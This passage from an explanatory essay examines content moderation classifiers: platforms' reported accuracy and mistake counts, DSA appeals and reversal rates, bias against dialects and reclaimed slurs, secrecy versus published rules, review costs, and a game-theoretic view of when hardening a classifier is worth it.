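Definitions may also change from one report to the next. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. It reported 91.8% for the second half, when the EU's standard reporting template first applied. The drop seems more likely to come from a new way of calculating the figure than from a sudden loss of accuracy.

### How many removals are mistakes?

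Platforms don't delete everything a classifier flags, so their removals are correct far more often than the flags in the example. Meta made millions of removals each day in December 2024, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in ten of them may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then raised its thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals, and switched off automated systems that made too many errors. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

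Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Both are small shares of what people see, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content grew by roughly 30–50%.

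Halving the number of mistakes is easier than halving the error rate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the number of mistakes depends on both how much the company removes and how often it is right. Meta acted on less content in a range of policy areas that quarter, so some of the drop in mistakes probably came from removing less. People whose posts stayed up benefited either way, but the drop doesn't show that the classifiers improved by as much.

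According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. These removals averaged about 570,000 a day but made up less than 0.1% of all content. In the following quarter, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called a very brief period.

Meta's overall precision of about 91% may also not reflect its precision on the rules that matter most to a particular user. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items for spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million items for spam with 95% precision and 8 million for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision would be 94%, even though four in ten removals for violence and incitement were mistakes.

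A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. Meta reports that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits large language models. Precision on Facebook didn't fall over roughly the same period. However, Meta had said it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so part of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

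### What can appeals show?

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the complaints that very large platforms decided under the Digital Services Act in the second half of 2025. They reversed 39% of 45.3 million decisions. TikTok reversed 46%, YouTube under 10%, and the online shop SHEIN 94%. A platform can have a low reversal rate because it was usually right or because it rarely admits that it was wrong, so these figures don't show that YouTube makes the fewest mistakes.

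Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, argue in their purely theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that reversals set a minimum for the number of mistakes. In their example, a platform aims to be wrong in at most 3% of its removals. It makes 1 million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, so the platform missed its target even if every removal that wasn't appealed was correct. If some reversals were goodwill gestures, the platform still missed its target unless these made up more than 36% of reversals.

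The minimum is valid only if the platform judged the appeal by the same rules and evidence as the original post, and if the reversals belong to the same set of removals. A low count of reversals doesn't show that few removals were wrong, since a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy but doesn't define it or require a target in advance. A platform could calculate its accuracy from appeals, and then appeals could not be used to check the reported figure.

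Comparing a platform's reversed decisions with its stated precision might help check that precision, but it can also mislead. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking in the EU on its own initiative. Its stated precision of 97.6% implies an error rate of only 2.4%. But that precision covers automated decisions, whereas users can also appeal decisions made by people, and some of the appeals may concern earlier removals. Agarwal and colleagues advise looking for such mismatches before concluding that the moderation is worse than reported.

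Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reports its decisions for the year to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 cases where it could examine removed content, and in 63% of over 2,100 cases where the platform had left reported content up. These figures suggest that platforms haven't simply chosen to remove too much or too little, although, like reversal rates on platforms' own appeals, they aren't error rates.

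Maynard's figures show platforms losing 85% of the disputes decided by bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose own rate of disagreement with platforms was 59%. Default rulings may explain most of the difference. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user in over 7,000 cases, 72% of its decisions, because the platform hadn't supplied the content. The 59% excludes these cases, and including them would raise it to 88%.

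Most of those default rulings concerned suspended accounts. People sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it received enough material to review fewer than 150, and ruled for the user in 35% of these. Closing accounts is one of the strongest deterrents against bulk spam, but mistaken closures harm honest users the most and seem to be the hardest to get reviewed. If the platform in the arithmetic example closed an account after every flag, it could close up to 5 million honest accounts a day.

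Appealing to the platform itself can be frustrating too. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram don't let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal. A person who quoted an insult to condemn it may need to explain that context.

### Who bears the mistakes?

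A classifier can have a low average false positive rate and still be nearly useless to a particular group. Suppose 1% of permitted posts in the earlier example are in a dialect the classifier handles badly, and it wrongly flags 10% of them. Those posts would account for a fifth of all wrong flags, while the false positive rate for everyone else would be 0.4%.

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that challenged hate speech, slurs that a community had reclaimed, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also missed much hate speech that avoided obvious words. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that classifiers were more likely to associate features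 of African-American English with hate speech.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Several of the other models are old, so newer ones may do better.

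Telling a model about reclaimed language didn't reliably solve the problem. When Chance and Chang changed one system's rules to allow such language, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system produced fewer false positives but became more likely to miss real abuse. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) also found that communities disagree among themselves about what to report. No setting will therefore satisfy everyone.

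Hardening a classifier against disguises also creates a problem for people who use coded words to discuss lawful subjects. When a filter blocks harmless statements because they contain sensitive words, as Twitch's AutoMod did, people have good reason to avoid those words. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may use the same coded words as communities that promote eating disorders. If a platform trains its classifier to treat those coded words as signs of a violation, that person can no longer discuss the subject in plain words or in code. Good counts of how often this happens are hard to find.

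Users may also alter a picture to obey the rules. A Czech photographer blurred the nipples in an artistic nude, as Meta's rules require, and Facebook removed it anyway. The photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025 and got the picture back in March 2026.

### Does secrecy help?

Platforms say that publishing their rules and detection methods in detail would help people evade them. In 2018 Facebook described Rosetta, software that reads the text in images so that other software can check it for hate speech and known hoaxes. Facebook was using it on a billion public images and videos a day. According to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI*, the anonymous leader of the QAnon conspiracy theory then linked to news articles about Rosetta, and followers began making memes with text they hoped it couldn't read.

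This partly supports the platforms. The followers apparently hadn't been trying to defeat Rosetta before they read about it, so publicity did lead to more attempts. But WIRED couldn't establish whether any of the memes worked, or how seriously anyone had tested them, so the case doesn't show that publication made evasion easier.

Pluralistic's *Content moderation is a security problem* argues that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody understanding it. Committed trolls have more time than their victims to open new accounts and discover the rules by trial and error. A harasser who knows the rules exactly can stay just within them, provoke the victim into breaking them, and then report the victim. The essay also objects that platforms often don't tell people which rule they broke, for fear that they would use the answer to get around it.

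WIRED reports that researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found ways to get images past the filters of WeChat, the Chinese social network, by experimenting with altered pictures. But evasion attempts that people discuss in public can help the defender. A journalist found many of the QAnon memes on the message board 8chan, where Facebook could have collected them too. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told WIRED that retraining a model on such examples takes between a few minutes and a few weeks, though he expected evaders to respond.

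The comparison with computer security has a weakness, however. Experts can publish a good encryption method because nobody knows a practical way to break it without the secret key. No moderation classifier is that hard to evade, so hiding a classifier's scores still has some value. Pluralistic concedes that secrecy stops some attackers, though not the capable ones.

The two sides are partly talking about different information. To get a fair hearing, a user needs to know the rule, which post broke it and how to answer the accusation, but not the classifier's score. Publishing the rules helps evaders somewhat, especially those who want to stay just inside them. But a bulk operator can spread the effort of discovering a hidden rule over a million posts, whereas an honest user who loses one post is left confused. That seems a good reason to publish rules and explain decisions while keeping scores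 and the details of detection private. Even a known threshold, such as the one Meta used for banning advertisers, helps an attacker less if they can't see their own score.

Tarleton Gillespie, who has written a book on content moderation, argued in WIRED that designers learn from attacks where a system is weak, and that shielding the system from attacks may leave a weakness undiscovered until it matters most. A platform can get much of that benefit while keeping details from the public by giving outside testers private access.

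### Computing, staff and delay

Checking a post costs very little, but a large platform has to check a billion a day. Among the list prices that Hartmann and colleagues collected, Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per 100 characters and Google charged five times as much. At those prices, checking a billion 100-character posts a day would cost $100,000 a day with Amazon and $500,000 with Google. A platform that runs its own software should pay less, but a defence that classifies every post ten times would still multiply its computing bill by about ten.

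Platforms can save money by using an expensive model only on posts that a cheap classifier has flagged. If the second check cost a tenth of a cent per post, checking the 5.9 million flagged posts in the first row of the table would cost about $5,900 a day. The second check can prevent many wrongful removals, but it doesn't catch disguised posts that the cheap classifier passed. To catch those as well, the platform would have to run the expensive model on the other 994 million posts, for nearly $1 million a day.

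Human review costs more. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post and works six hours a day, checking 5.9 million flags a day takes about 8,200 people. Halving the false positive rate cuts that to about 4,700. According to its first-quarter report for 2025, Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models rate it as very unlikely that the posts break the rules.

The platform also has to decide what happens to a post while it waits for review. If the platform holds flagged posts back, it delays five honest people for every rule-breaker it stops. If it shows them in the meantime, some will do harm before anyone reviews them. Outside review is much slower, and decisions at Appeals Centre Europe take 65 days on average.

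### When is a defence worth its cost?

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) treats the decision to defend a classifier as a game in which attacker and defender both consider their costs. Its main example compares an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist small malicious changes. The training cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% but raised it on altered ones. The defended classifier gets more pictures right overall only if attackers have altered more than about 17% of them.

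In general, let *L* be the accuracy that a defence loses on ordinary items and *G* the accuracy it gains on altered ones. If the two classifiers cost the same to run, the defence is worthwhile when the share of altered items is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*).

Samsinger and colleagues think that attackers may realistically control as little as 1% of items. If so, a sensible defender might keep the ordinary classifier even under constant attack.

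Attackers in the game also stop if attacking is unprofitable, and their break-even point follows the same formula as the spammer's. Making failed attacks more expensive can therefore partly replace hardening the classifier, as long as the platform doesn't close too many honest accounts.

The 17% depends on the assumption that every mistake does equal harm, which is rarely true in moderation. In the earlier example, hardening the classifier produced 40 wrong flags for each extra catch, so it is worthwhile only if a missed post does more than 40 times as much harm as a wrong flag. A missed attempt to groom a child easily does that much harm, but a missed advertisement for cheap pills probably doesn't. If the attackers posted ten times as many disguised posts, there would be only four wrong flags for each extra catch. The platform can also reduce the harm of a wrong flag by sending the post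 for a quick review instead of deleting it.

The number of attackers also depends on the defence. Samsinger and colleagues show that neither side can settle on a single policy if attacks are worthwhile against the ordinary classifier but not the hardened one, and attackers can alter enough items to matter. When the platform always uses the hardened classifier, attackers give up, and the platform still has that classifier's false alarms but almost no attacks to catch. If it then returns to the ordinary classifier to spare its users, attacking becomes worthwhile again.
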